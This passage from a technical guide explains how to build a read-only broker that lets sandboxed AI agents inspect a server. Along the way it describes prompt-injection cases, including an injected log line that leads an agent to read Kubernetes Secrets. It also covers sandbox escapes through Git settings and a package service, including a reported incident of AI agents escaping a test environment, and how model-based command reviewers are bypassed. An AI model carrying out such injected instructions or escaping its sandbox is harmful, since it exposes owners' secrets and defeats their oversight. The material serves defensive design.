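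| `dir_sizes(place="/home")` | Refused by the schema check | "place must be var or web_logs. If the diagnosis needs another directory, tell the user." |
| `read_log(file="access.log", lines=200, follow=true)` | Refused by the schema check | "read_log has no parameter called follow. To get newer lines, call read_log again later." |
| `restart_service(service="nginx")` | Refused by the policy | "Unknown operation. This broker only reads. If a restart would help, recommend it in your answer." |

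Several of these refusals include a next step for the agent. Suggesting that it look for "another way" would be unwise, because it might find one through a different tool.

The refusal for `old.log` is deliberately vague. The agent would receive the same message if the file didn't exist or if the broker's account couldn't read it. Separate messages would help an attacker find out what is on the server.

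### Writing the log entry

The broker records each request, including those it refuses. An entry for the access log might be:

```
09:14:03 caller=agent-3 id=41 read_log web_logs/access.log
         lines=200 status=ok bytes=18240 time=12ms
```

Brightwave's broker logs each action, when it happened, its outcome and the grant that permitted it. It leaves out file contents and full paths, because a list of the private files somebody has opened is itself sensitive. The broker should also escape line breaks in any values the agent supplies, since a caller could otherwise use them to forge a log entry.

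Brightwave's broker records each change before making it, and refuses to make the change if it can't save the record. A read-only broker has some reason to follow the same rule, because a read can disclose a secret even though it can't destroy data. But if the broker keeps its log under `/var`, it will refuse every request when `/var` is full, which is when the agent in the example needs it. The log should be on a separate filesystem or another machine, and `read_log` should not be able to open it.

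### Codex's interception protocol

An optional mechanism in Codex uses a different design. The agent writes ordinary shell commands, which run in a sandbox on the user's computer, and Codex decides how to handle each program when the shell tries to start it. The protocol's README, part of a code change titled *refactor* (Bolin, 2026), describes how this works.

The shell is a patched one that starts a small wrapper program in place of each program it was about to launch. The wrapper sends the intended program and arguments to a server outside the sandbox, over a file descriptor that it inherited. The server gives one of three answers:

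- *Run.* The wrapper starts the program inside the sandbox.
- *Escalate.* The wrapper forwards its file descriptors to the server, which starts the program outside the sandbox with the same input and output. When the program finishes, the server returns its exit code to the wrapper.
- *Deny.* The wrapper prints an error and exits with code 1.

Suppose the agent runs `gh pr list | grep timeout` to find pull requests that mention a timeout. If the rules allow `gh pr list`, the server can run `gh` outside the sandbox, where it has the user's login. The output goes straight through the pipe to `grep`, which runs inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, the earlier tool likewise kept programs in the sandbox if they matched no rule. A broker has no sandbox for unlisted requests, so it has to refuse them.

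The main advantage is accuracy. The shell has finished transforming the line by the time the wrapper runs, so the server receives the real argument vector. It also receives the program's path instead of an ambiguous name. At first, the shell could pass on a relative path, as Bolin explained in *Commit graph* (2026) when correcting the problem.

But the wrapper catches only programs that the patched shell starts. In *runtime*, project developer bolinfest (2026) described a command that starts Python, which then starts a shell script. Codex can intercept the script's commands only if the script finds the patched shell and Python has left the descriptor open. Otherwise, they run or fail in the original sandbox, and Codex never gets an approval request. This is safe for commands that needed to escape the sandbox, but a rule that forbids a program wouldn't stop it from running inside the sandbox.

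Forwarding descriptors also means that an escalated program's output doesn't pass through the server, so the server can't shorten it or remove secrets, whereas a broker can do both. The rules must be written as carefully as any others that accept an argument vector, because an escalated program runs on the host with arguments the agent wrote.

The protocol has been difficult to get right. At first, an approval couldn't include sandbox settings, so some scripts could run with no sandbox when they should have kept a limited one. In *feat*, Bolin extended the protocol to carry those settings. In March 2026, Bolin and colleagues also fixed errors in how Codex passed descriptors between processes.

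Interception can also confuse the user, because a shell may run commands from its startup files before the one the agent requested, and Codex may ask for approval of those too. owenlin0 (2026) considered that a user expecting a test to run might instead be asked about a settings file, but decided that intercepting every launch was much safer.

OpenAI was still developing the mechanism in June 2026. In March it had removed the patched version of bash and the MCP package, but kept a patched version of zsh, a similar shell. Codex packages began to include the patched zsh in May, for platforms that had a build of it. Users have to turn the mechanism on. According to *feat* (bolinfest, 2026), combining it with Codex's newer command tool requires three separate settings, one of which was still marked as under development.

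Where that combination is active, the model can't choose a different shell, because that would bypass the interception. If it tries, Codex rejects the request with an explanation, as bolinfest (2026) noted in *refactor*. The interception works only on the user's own computer. Codex runs commands in remote environments without it, so an agent in the cloud that needs facts about a server would still need a broker there.

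## Preventing a read-only call from gaining more authority

A broker can check a request correctly, run exactly the command it approved and still do something its owner never meant to allow. The command runs with the host's authority, and its effect may depend on things the request doesn't mention, such as a settings file, a stored login or a service it connects to. An agent that can influence one of these may be able to write files or run programs through a call that looks like a read.

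### The compiler and the billing file

The standard example, described in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. A customer could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

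The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the permission on its own directory. It could not specify to the operating system which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy called such a program a *confused deputy*. It has more authority than its caller, who can lead it to use that authority on their behalf.

Hardy found a problem with each obvious check. The compiler couldn't refuse every name in its own directory, because some people might have a good reason to write there. A check for the billing file would have missed the other sensitive files. The code was correct when its author wrote it, and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. A broker's owner should therefore review its operations again whenever the broker's account gains a permission, even if the whitelist hasn't changed.

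Hardy's remedy was a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability to supply for that file. The sample broker in the previous section handles logs similarly, because `tail` receives an already open file and never looks up a name.

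In a broker, the agent's parameters correspond to the debugging file's name, and the host account corresponds to the compiler's extra permission. But a sandboxed agent usually has no authority on the host, so everything the broker does for it uses the broker's authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as an access that the deputy's permissions allow but the requesting user's do not. If the agent counted as the user, every useful call to a broker would meet that definition. The broker therefore has to check each request against what the policy grants the caller, rather than against the caller's own permissions on the host.

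A read-only call can also gain authority when the agent has more access than the person using it. In the paper's example, an employee who can't access the personnel database asks an agent that can to list everyone's salary. A broker that identifies only the sandbox wouldn't detect the difference in access. If an owner's staff have different rights, each group needs its own sandbox and policy.

A whitelist needs to check whether the values in a call are permitted, as well as the operation's name and the values' types. A type check rejects a malformed account number but accepts an attacker's real one. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools the model can call, but none checks whether the values in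 a call are permitted unless a developer adds that check. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code redirected payouts to an unapproved account. Checking the account against a list of approved ones stopped the same call.

The sample broker makes this kind of check when it looks up `web_logs` in its table of places. Mellafe Zuvic adds that no part of such a table may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because text that corrupts a request could then corrupt the table too. Under this rule, the agent cannot draft its own policy.

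### Settings that the agent can write

Many programs read settings from the directory they work in, and some settings name another program to run. This is dangerous when the sandbox and the host share a directory, as they often do with coding agents because the developer wants to see the agent's edits. The agent can change a settings file there and then ask the broker for a report. The request looks normal, but the program that produces the report runs on the host and follows the agent's settings.

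Git's manual warns that some settings and hooks (scripts that Git runs at certain points) can execute arbitrary shell commands. It advises against running Git in a repository whose `.git` directory, which holds its settings and history, comes from an untrusted source. According to GCVE's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), versions of the code editor Cursor before 2.5 did not properly protect `.git` settings. An agent following an injected instruction could write settings that ran code outside the sandbox the next time Git used them, without any user action. Version 2.5 fixed the flaw, and CISA's assessment on the day of publication listed no exploitation.

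By default, Git refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another account. A broker with its own account may therefore get an error in a directory the agent created. Adding the directory to Git's list of safe directories stops the error but removes the protection. The default also doesn't protect the broker if it uses the account that owns the agent's files.

The simplest remedy is to leave the operation off the whitelist. An agent that can write to a directory can usually read it too, so it can run `git status` in its own sandbox, where a malicious setting gives it no extra authority.

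If the host has to run the program, the owner can write-protect the settings. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, does this for Git. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands can write to the project but not to its Git metadata, even if the user approves writing everywhere. The documentation also lists the gaps:

- The agent can create a second repository inside the project and control its settings.
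- On Linux, Zed determines what to protect when it creates the sandbox. An agent with access to a directory that isn't yet a repository can therefore turn it into one.
- Ordinary project files can have the same effect as settings. If a developer later runs the build tool `make` outside the sandbox, it executes whatever the agent wrote in the project's Makefile.

Some programs can ignore local settings. *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, a 2017 message to Git's mailing list, gives the example of `perf`, a Linux performance tool that used to read a settings file from the current directory but now reads only the user's and the system's files. The message proposed that Git accept only a list of safe settings from a repository. Git still runs commands named in a repository's settings, but a repository can't change some protections. For example, Git's documentation describes an option that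 guards against bare repositories hidden inside a project. Git accepts this option only from settings outside the repository.

A broker can also work from a snapshot. Cloning a repository doesn't copy its settings or hooks, so Git's manual recommends cloning an untrusted one with the `--no-local` option to get a clean copy. An ordinary file copy would include the settings. The clone leaves out uncommitted changes, so the broker can use it to answer questions about a project's history but not about work in progress.

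Making the clone still requires running Git once on the untrusted repository. Git restricts which settings and hooks apply during this step, but GCVE's *CVE-2024-32465* (2024) describes flaws that let an attacker bypass those protections. According to the manual, the safest approach is to have an unprivileged account serve the repository for cloning.

A reviewer can check for this problem by listing every place where a permitted program looks for settings, including the working directory, its parents, the account's home directory and any file named in an environment variable. If the agent, or a job that unpacks the agent's files, can write to any of these places, the policy may have the problem. The sample policy passes this check because the agent in the full-disk example can't write anywhere on the server.

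### A credential that reaches too far

The settings file for `kubectl`, the Kubernetes command-line client, can also name a program that fetches login details, and `kubectl` runs that program with the user's full privileges (Kubernetes, 2026). A beta feature in version 1.35 can block all such programs or allow only those on a list, but the default allows all of them. Even with safe settings, the login itself may allow far more than the owner intended.

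Suppose an online shop runs on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together, and an agent has to find out why the checkout page is failing. The agent needs to see the shop's pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. The owner allows `kubectl get` with any arguments, as OpenAI's internal Codex rule does, and lets the broker use the administrator's login because that login is already on the host.

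The agent lists the pods and finds that one keeps restarting. It then reads that pod's log, which contains an injected instruction to request the cluster's Secrets. `kubectl get` returns those too, including the database password. The command changed nothing, so it was read-only in the sense the owner intended.

The owner could narrow the entry to `kubectl get pods`, but the broker would then have to recognize every way a request can include something else. `kubectl` accepts several object types in one request, so a loose pattern might match a request for both pods and Secrets. Narrowing the entry also doesn't change the login, so another operation that uses it, or a thief who copies it, still has the administrator's authority.

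An account with fewer permissions solves this because Kubernetes itself refuses the request. A Kubernetes permission combines a verb, such as `get`, with a type of object. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* gives the example of a `pod-reader` role that allows `get`, `list` and `watch` on pods. The page also recommends giving a role to an account created for one application. The broker's account could have `get` and `list` on pods in the shop's namespace (a named division of the cluster), plus `get` on their logs. It doesn't need `watch`, which reports changes as they happen.

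The table compares the two repairs.

| Request | Administrator's login, but the list allows only `kubectl get pods` | Narrow account, but the list allows any `kubectl get` |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's pods | Kubernetes returns them. | Kubernetes returns them. |
| The shop's Secrets | The broker refuses, provided its rule recognizes the request. | Kubernetes refuses, however the agent words the request. |
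| Pods in another namespace | Kubernetes returns them unless the broker also checks the namespace. | Kubernetes refuses. |
| Any request from a thief with a copy of the login | Kubernetes allows whatever the administrator may do. | Kubernetes allows only reads of the shop's pods and their logs. |

The owner still needs a narrow command list, because the account's permissions apply only to requests that reach Kubernetes. They don't block a `kubectl` option that selects a different settings file on the host. A pod's description can also contain a password if a developer typed one into the pod's settings, so the broker should return selected fields instead of the whole description.

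#### Read permissions that allow more than reading

The names of Kubernetes permissions can mislead an owner building a read-only account. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that `list` and `watch` reveal the contents of Secrets just as `get` does, so an account that loses `get` but keeps `list` can still read them. Wildcard permissions are also risky because they cover object types added later.

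Kubernetes has a built-in `view` role, which allows read-only access to most objects in a namespace but not to Secrets. According to the Kubernetes documentation, reading Secrets gives access to the credentials of the namespace's service accounts, which are the identities that programs use. The reader could then act as any of those accounts, which the documentation calls a form of privilege escalation. If one of the accounts can deploy software, an agent that can read its credentials and reach the cluster by another route can deploy software too.

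The `get` permission on `nodes/proxy` allows a caller to run commands in every pod on the machines the permission covers, without any stolen credential. According to the Kubernetes documentation, this permission is not read-only, and such access bypasses the audit log. A reviewer who searched a role only for write verbs such as `create` and `delete` would miss it.

The restriction also has to be part of the credential, not just the agent's instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a read-only task could end in a payment. A user asks one agent to summarize invoices, and an email it reads contains a request to pay somebody. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without the read-only restriction. The second agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the call and has no way to check that the user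 only wanted a summary. The payment would have failed if the credential had only allowed reading invoices.

A reviewer should look for credentials created for another person or purpose. StigaView's *CNTR K8 001163*, an entry from a US defense checklist for Kubernetes, applies a strict version of this test, treating any account that can read Secrets without a documented requirement as a finding. The remedy is to remove the account's `get`, `list` and `watch` permissions. The reviewer can also run `kubectl auth can-i --list` under the broker's account to see what it may do in a namespace. If the broker only reports on a few pods, a long list of permissions suggests that it has more access than it needs.

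### A flaw in the broker or in an allowed service

A correct list, safe settings and a narrow credential don't help if the program that receives the request has a flaw. In July 2026, AI agents got out of a test environment through a package service they had permission to use, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that owners usually judge an allowed service by what data could leave through it. They should also consider what an agent could reach by taking the service over. A package service may look harmless because its clients only download files from it, but it has its own network connections, and an agent that controls the service can use them. GitLab recommends four measures:

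- Block the functions that an ordinary client never needs, such as administration.
- Limit the service's own connections to the places it has to contact.
- Watch for unusual use, such as long connections or large amounts of data leaving.
- Treat any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were open to the internet.

The last and most demanding measure is to update any internal service the broker queries, such as a monitoring service used by its `fetch_status` operation, as promptly as the public website. Many companies update internal servers more slowly than public ones. The broker should also request one fixed page from the monitoring service, so that the agent can't choose another function at the same address.

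The broker also needs limited privileges, because its parser handles every message a compromised sandbox sends. If the broker ran as administrator, an attacker who took it over would control the whole server. Taking over the sample broker gives them only an ordinary account that can read a few logs, because `lsof` runs in a separate scheduled job.

Zed applies this reasoning to Bubblewrap, the Linux program that creates its sandbox. Some versions of Bubblewrap run with administrator rights even when an ordinary user starts them. Zed rejects those versions because they would use those rights while processing arguments that the model had partly influenced. Zed also prevents sandboxed commands from opening Unix sockets, since a service such as a container manager might run commands for them outside the sandbox. An agent that uses a broker needs an exception for the broker's socket and no other.

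A whitelist entry needs closer review than `df` if it passes the agent's values to a program with administrator rights, or to a service with its own logins or network access. Such an entry doesn't have to be removed from the list.

### Judging an entry by what it can reach

Because of these three problems, a reviewer should judge each whitelist entry by what its program can reach rather than by what the entry normally returns. The reviewer assumes that the agent has full control of the program and asks what the program could then read, change or contact. The table applies this rule to three operations from the sample policy and two others.

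| Entry | What it normally returns | What the program behind it can reach | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `disk_free` | Free space on each filesystem | Whatever the broker's ordinary account can read | Keep |
| `deleted_files` | A list that a scheduled job saved | The same account. The job has administrator rights, but takes no values from the agent. | Keep |
| `service_status` | Two fields about a service | systemd, which can stop services for an account with permission | Keep, after checking that the account has no such permission |
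| Cluster version, through the administrator's login | A short version number | Everything in the cluster | Use a separate account |
| Package search, through an internal service | Names and version numbers | Every system the service can contact | Limit the service's connections first |

The cluster version is the least interesting reply in the table, but the entry that returns it is one of the most dangerous. An operation that returns whole log files may be safer if it runs under an account with few permissions and the logs contain no secrets. Assuming that an attacker has complete control of the program is pessimistic for one like `df`, but it means the reviewer doesn't have to predict which bug the attacker will find.

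### Judging calls together

An agent can combine two calls that are each harmless on their own. It might use its own file tool to edit a Makefile in a shared project as part of its job, then ask the broker to list the project's build targets. If the broker uses `make` to produce the list, `make` may execute some of what the agent wrote. The file tool and the broker each check only the call they receive.

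A read can also return something a later call needs, such as a token that another of the agent's tools accepts. This can also happen between two agents that can exchange messages or files. If one is allowed to read customer records and the other is allowed to send email, the owner has to judge them as a single agent that can do both.

Checking every pair of calls becomes impractical as the number of calls grows. An agent with five broker operations and three other tools has 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs of different calls, which a reviewer could examine in an afternoon. With 40 commands there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 pairs, and some attacks need three steps. It is easier to list what the calls could share. The reviewer finds out which host programs read each place the agent can write, and which of the agent's tools would accept each kind of credential that a reply could contain. Removing a shared place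 or credential breaks every combination that depends on it.

Some researchers propose that the system enforce limits on combinations while the agent works. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the least privilege that the user's task requires. By that definition, an agent diagnosing a full disk escalates if it reads customer records, even if the whitelist allows the read. The paper reports that its access-control system blocked various attacks with few false alarms. A broker usually doesn't know the user's task, but an owner can get part of the benefit by writing a separate policy for each job.

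*Conflux* (2026) proposes recording whose content contributed to a decision and allowing the resulting action only if all of those people have permission for it. Because the record carries over from one call to the next, this could catch a combination of calls that separate checks miss.

The rule would be hard to apply to server logs. Once the agent had read a visitor's text in the web log, the visitor's lack of permission would block every later request to the broker, and the diagnosis would stop. But if the record named only the web server as the log's author, the visitor's influence would go unnoticed. The published evidence is also limited, since the checks used simplified models of the defense up to a fixed bound, and runs on an agent benchmark covered only read-only actions.

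A cruder rule would suit the full-disk example better. Once `read_log` has returned text from outsiders, the harness keeps every tool that can send data out disabled until the session ends. The agent can still ask the broker for facts about the disk, and a person can pass on the agent's answer.

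## Adding checks behind the whitelist

The rules described so far work only if somebody judged a command correctly before it ran. If a reviewer overlooked an option, or the broker parsed a request differently from the program, the program starts anyway. The operating system can provide a second check because it controls what a process does while it runs, and can refuse a write no matter how the request was worded or why the broker approved it. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's sandbox holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", whereas its permission rules depend on the text of the command.

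Telling the model not to write files does not replace either check. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) separates instructions, permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation into four layers, and treats only the instructions as advisory. Some agents do not run a sandbox by default. OpenCode has permission rules but no operating-system sandbox, according to *Harness Engineering*, and Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on.

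### Restricting the running command

Suppose a whitelist wrongly admits `git branch release-7`, the branch-creating command from the earlier example. If the broker started Git with a read-only view of the filesystem, the kernel blocks the write and the repository stays the same. Git exits with an error message, so the agent doesn't get misleading empty output.

On Linux, the broker can set up the restrictions after creating a process but before starting the program in it:

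1. It gives the process its own view of the directory tree, makes that view read-only, and leaves out directories the operation doesn't need.
2. It gives the process a separate network with no connection to anything.
3. It switches to an ordinary account and tells the kernel never to grant the process more privileges, so `sudo` has no effect.
4. It installs a filter on *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the kernel, such as opening a file or creating a connection.

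Any program the command starts inherits these restrictions, so launching a shell doesn't remove them. Existing tools such as Bubblewrap and systemd can do most of the setup.

The table shows which whitelist errors each measure makes harmless.

| Measure | Error it makes harmless | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only view | The list admits an option that writes, empties or deletes a file. | The command can read secrets. Reading a named pipe still removes its data. |
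| Unneeded directories left out | A faulty path check lets a request name a private key elsewhere on the disk. | The permitted directory may itself contain a secret. |
| No network | The list admits an option that contacts another machine. | Data can still leave in the broker's reply. |
| Ordinary account | The list admits a command that only an administrator should run. | The command can do anything the account may do. |
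| System-call filter | An approved program tries to stop another process or take control of it. | The filter has to allow the calls that ordinary reads use. |

Together, these measures would have limited both of the Claude Code flaws described earlier. Without network access, the command in CVE-2025-55284 could not have sent the stolen file. An attacker exploiting CVE-2025-66032 could still have run code that printed any file it could read, but that code could not have changed the host's files or contacted another machine.

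The right filesystem view depends on the operation. In the sample policy, `tail` receives an open log file, so its view can leave out `/var`. `dir_sizes` needs only `/var`. `disk_free` needs the whole tree, because `df` reports only the filesystems in its view.

A process can still connect to a Unix socket in a read-only directory and request a change from the service behind it. *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running several coding agents on one machine, has this problem because its read-only view of the whole filesystem includes the sockets of other agents. It therefore requires a random token for each connection. A broker can hide the sockets or block them with the system-call filter, as an optional component of Claude Code's sandbox does. The filter can't limit reads to one directory, because it checks only the numbers in a system call, and a file name is passed as a pointer that the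 filter can't follow.

#### When the restrictions fail to start

A sandbox may not start on every server. For example, the default security policy in Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevents Bubblewrap from creating the isolation it needs. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, though a setting makes the program exit instead. Claude Code may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and the retry needs no approval if an allow rule matches the command. A broker should not run commands unsandboxed in either case, because nobody is present to notice that the second check is missing.

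*Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in restricted environments, tests each sandbox before the agent starts. Some tests attempt a forbidden operation directly, others try to bypass the restriction, and others confirm that permitted operations still work. If the restrictions aren't in place, the system discards the sandbox and creates a new one. A broker could run a shorter set of tests at startup by trying to write a file, open a connection and read a log. It should refuse requests unless the write and the connection fail and the read succeeds.

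### NVIDIA's controls

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that looks for weaknesses by attacking systems, published a ranking of controls for coding agents. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes three of them mandatory:

- *Block network connections except to known-good locations.* This prevents an attacker from sending data out or controlling the machine remotely.
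- *Block writes outside the workspace.* A shell's startup file runs automatically, for instance, so an attacker who can change it can run code later outside the sandbox.
- *Block writes to the agent's configuration files, including those in the workspace.* These files can name programs that run outside the sandbox. Only the user should edit them, by hand, and the editor shouldn't offer to approve a change.

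The guidance also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, putting the whole code editor in the sandbox, and using a virtual machine with its own kernel. It advises keeping secrets out of the agent's environment and clearing old material from the sandbox. The user should approve an action that would break the isolation every time, since approving it once for all later uses is not an adequate control.

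A read-only broker can easily meet the three mandatory controls for commands that need neither the network nor a place to write. But the ranking doesn't otherwise suit a broker. It only recommends blocking reads, which is reasonable for a coding agent that can't send data out. Limiting reads is essential for a broker, because its output goes to an agent that may well have network access. A virtual machine would defeat the broker's purpose, because the broker's commands have to inspect the host itself.

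NVIDIA argues that the operating system should enforce restrictions because an application can inspect a tool call but loses control once the call starts another program. Attackers often exploit this by using an approved tool to reach a restricted one.

### Whether a sandbox makes the list unnecessary

NVIDIA's guidance leaves out command lists on the grounds that operating-system restrictions "should make command-level blocks redundant", though it says a list may help if the sandbox is misconfigured. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Code* claims that sandboxing fully isolates even a successful prompt injection. The case for relying on a sandbox is that it doesn't have to interpret commands, so it needs no table of Git options and a new option in `sort` can't get round it. Trail of Bits also ranks a sandbox above a list of safe commands.

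The objection is that some commands have to run outside the agent's sandbox because the information they need is on the host. OpenAI's prefix rules for Codex control which commands may do so. Claude Code has a similar setting for commands that don't work in its sandbox. These commands run with the user's full access, and Claude Code doesn't ask for approval if it classifies them as read-only. In both products, the list is the main control over commands outside the sandbox, where a mistake in it has the most serious consequences.

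*ParseGap* (2026) has evidence for both positions. In 83 test cases inside a read-only sandbox, commands that Codex's rules could misjudge made no lasting file changes. However, Codex skipped the sandbox when a command matched an allow rule.

A sandbox around individual commands also has limits. *Names Are Not Objects* reports that a whitelist blocked 8 of 74 attacks by a hijacked coding agent and a command sandbox blocked 18. Hooks still ran inside the sandbox. All eight attacks that planted files for a developer to run later also succeeded, because the developer ran the files outside the sandbox. These results are less discouraging for a read-only broker, whose commands have nowhere to plant a file. But they suggest that "sandboxed" is not a sufficient answer when a reviewer asks what an agent can do.

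NVIDIA is right about commands that an agent runs on its own copy of a project. The broker doesn't need a list for those, because they never reach it. For commands that inspect the host, the agent's sandbox is no help, but the broker can run each one in a separate sandbox with a read-only view of the real machine. That sandbox catches most mistakes about whether a command writes to the disk. The list still has to cover three things:

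- *Which reads to allow.* The kernel can confine `tail` to a directory, but it can't tell a harmless log from one full of session tokens.
- *What to ask a service.* When `kubectl` connects to a cluster, the kernel sees an encrypted connection whether the request lists the pods or deletes them. The command list and the permissions of the Kubernetes account have to make that distinction.
- *What runs with extra privileges.* The scheduled `lsof` job can't run under an ordinary account, so the policy has to keep the agent's values out of it.

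In the sample policy, `disk_free`, `dir_sizes` and `read_log` can all run without network access, sockets or write access. `deleted_files` doesn't start a program. Only `service_status` needs a socket, to reach systemd. A mistake in the rule for `du` might reveal some directory names, but a mistake in `service_status` could stop the website if the account has permission to do that, so reviewers should spend most of their time on `service_status`.

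### Using a model as a reviewer

The kernel has no information about why an agent requests a file, so some developers have added a language model to evaluate requests. Two such systems were published in 2026. AgentBouncer evaluates the operations a program attempts as it runs, while CARE evaluates the text of a command before it runs.

#### AgentBouncer

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) pauses certain system calls made by a coding agent's tools, including calls that open files, start programs or connect to a network. It first looks for a decision it has already made in the same session, then for a match among 60 fixed permissions for system programs, shared libraries and the like. It can also extend an earlier approval to everything else in a directory.

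If none of these applies, a model receives the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for it. The model judges whether the access is safe and whether the task needs it. It refuses anything unsafe, and the less necessary the access seems, the more certain it has to be that the access is safe. A refused call fails with an ordinary permission error, and the rest of the tool can keep running. A proxy submits web requests to the same checks.

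Joos and Pradel combined 85 malicious goals with real bug-fixing tasks. They delivered each goal in four ways (injected text, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned repository), which made 340 attacks. They compared AgentBouncer with six baselines:

- an agent with no defense;
- AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to tool calls;
- Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, applied once to the initial prompt;
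- Llama Guard applied to every tool call;
- Drift, which compares each call with a plan;
- AgentSentinel, which watches what programs do and stops them afterwards.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tool calls blocked | Tasks solved when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | None | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 25.9% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard on the prompt | 84.1% | Does not check calls | 75.3% |
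| Llama Guard on each call | 11.5% | 71.6% | 1.2% |
| Drift | 83.5% | 1.0% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 3.4% | 72.9% |

Running Llama Guard on each call stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing most of the agent's work. AgentSentinel often acted too late, so 24 attacks took full effect before it stopped the process. AgentBouncer's wrong refusals made only 0.25% of harmless tool calls fail, because many calls still work after a refusal. For example, `ls` prints a number if it can't look up a user's name.

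AgentBouncer increased the average task time from 60 to 108 seconds. The model made only about 8 of the 28,167 decisions in a typical task, at 3.3 seconds each. Without the fixed permissions and saved decisions, the model would have needed more than 25 hours per task.

The 36 attacks that got through are the most relevant result for a read-only broker. In most of them, the access did not look clearly malicious, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without doing anything else with it. In one scenario, the model usually let an attack read a security configuration file but always refused to let it post the contents to another machine, so the contents did not leak that way even when the read was approved. A read-only broker can't rely on blocking a later step, because its reply to the read already delivers the contents.

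Joos and Pradel also tested AgentBouncer without the model, refusing everything that the 60 permissions didn't cover. No attacks succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks, mainly because it couldn't write to the repository. That is too few for a bug-fixing agent, but a read-only broker is supposed to refuse writes, so it can use fixed restrictions without this problem. Joos and Pradel accept that a fixed policy may be enough for tasks with a known pattern.

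#### CARE

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that examines a shell command before it runs. The checker first rewrites the command in a standard form, for instance by removing wrappers and decoding disguised text. It then scores the command on its structure, what the program usually does, which paths it uses and whether it matches any of 139 dangerous patterns. The checker allows commands with low scores and refuses those with high ones. It sends some of those in between to a model, which decides without seeing the user's request or the conversation.

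The main test used 549 commands, 220 harmful and 329 safe. Liu and colleagues compared CARE with ten alternatives, including no protection, simple rules, and safety models from IBM, Meta and OpenAI. The table shows both versions of CARE and three of the alternatives.

| Checker | Harmful commands allowed | Safe commands refused | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw4Layer (fixed rules) | 42.7% | 0.3% | 0.02 ms |
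| A general model judging every command | 32.7% | 11.3% | 45.9 ms |
| Granite Guardian (IBM's safety model) | 17.7% | 45.9% | 17.3 ms |
| CARE without its model | 24.1% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with its model | 24.1% | 0.9% | 2.32 ms |

CARE used its model to check 23 commands. The model corrected three wrong refusals, all of harmless file copies between machines, and caught no additional harmful commands. Three corrections are too few to show a reliable difference.

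The model did worse in a second test. Liu and colleagues had a language model write 600 attack commands and ran them in a container. With no checker, 74.8% succeeded. CARE's fixed rules reduced this to 37.3%, but adding the model raised it to 52.5%, letting 91 more harmful commands through. The same model wrote and judged the attacks, which Liu and colleagues think may be why it approved so many.

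Even in the better test, CARE let through almost a quarter of the harmful commands. Liu and colleagues describe it as partial risk reduction and say that sandboxing is still necessary. CARE's approval also doesn't mean that a command is read-only, because its safe commands include one that installs software packages.

#### Where a model could help a broker

A model can take the purpose of a request into account, which a fixed rule can't. AgentBouncer's model might let an agent edit a shell's startup file if the user asked for a change to `PATH`, but refuse the same edit during work on a README. This ability would add little to the sample broker, because its owner chose all five operations for one purpose. The broker also gets all its information about the user's task from the agent, and an attacker may have influenced that information.

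The reviewing model can be misled in the same way as the agent. AgentBouncer doesn't show its model tool output, but the model still reads the task description. Attacks that injected text into the description succeeded 14.1% of the time, versus 7.1% for other attacks, although most of the successful ones were not clearly harmful. Saving a decision can also carry an error over to later commands. In one case, the model approved a harmless read and extended the approval to all of `/sys`, which later let an attack read a kernel setting without another check.

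An owner who still wants a model should let it refuse requests the whitelist allows, but never approve ones the whitelist refuses. The model then can't expose anything the list protects, although it can still spoil a diagnosis by refusing a useful read. In CARE, the model can approve a command that the fixed rules alone would block, which is how the 91 extra attacks got through. Anthropic describes the classifier that can replace approval prompts in Claude Code as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". Red Hat also uses a gatekeeper model, which the next section covers.

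A model could be more useful for reading the broker's log. For example, an agent diagnosing a full disk could request the same web log 300 times without breaking any rule in the sample policy. A model might flag the repeated requests before a person notices them.

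## Deciding how narrow the whitelist should be

A reviewer can misjudge any entry on a whitelist, so a short list is safer than a long one. But an agent that can't get the fact it needs gives no answer or a wrong one, and the people who rely on it may look for a way around the broker. Red Hat ran into this problem with its MCP server for Enterprise Linux, which began with a short list of fixed tools. Red Hat later let the model write its own scripts.

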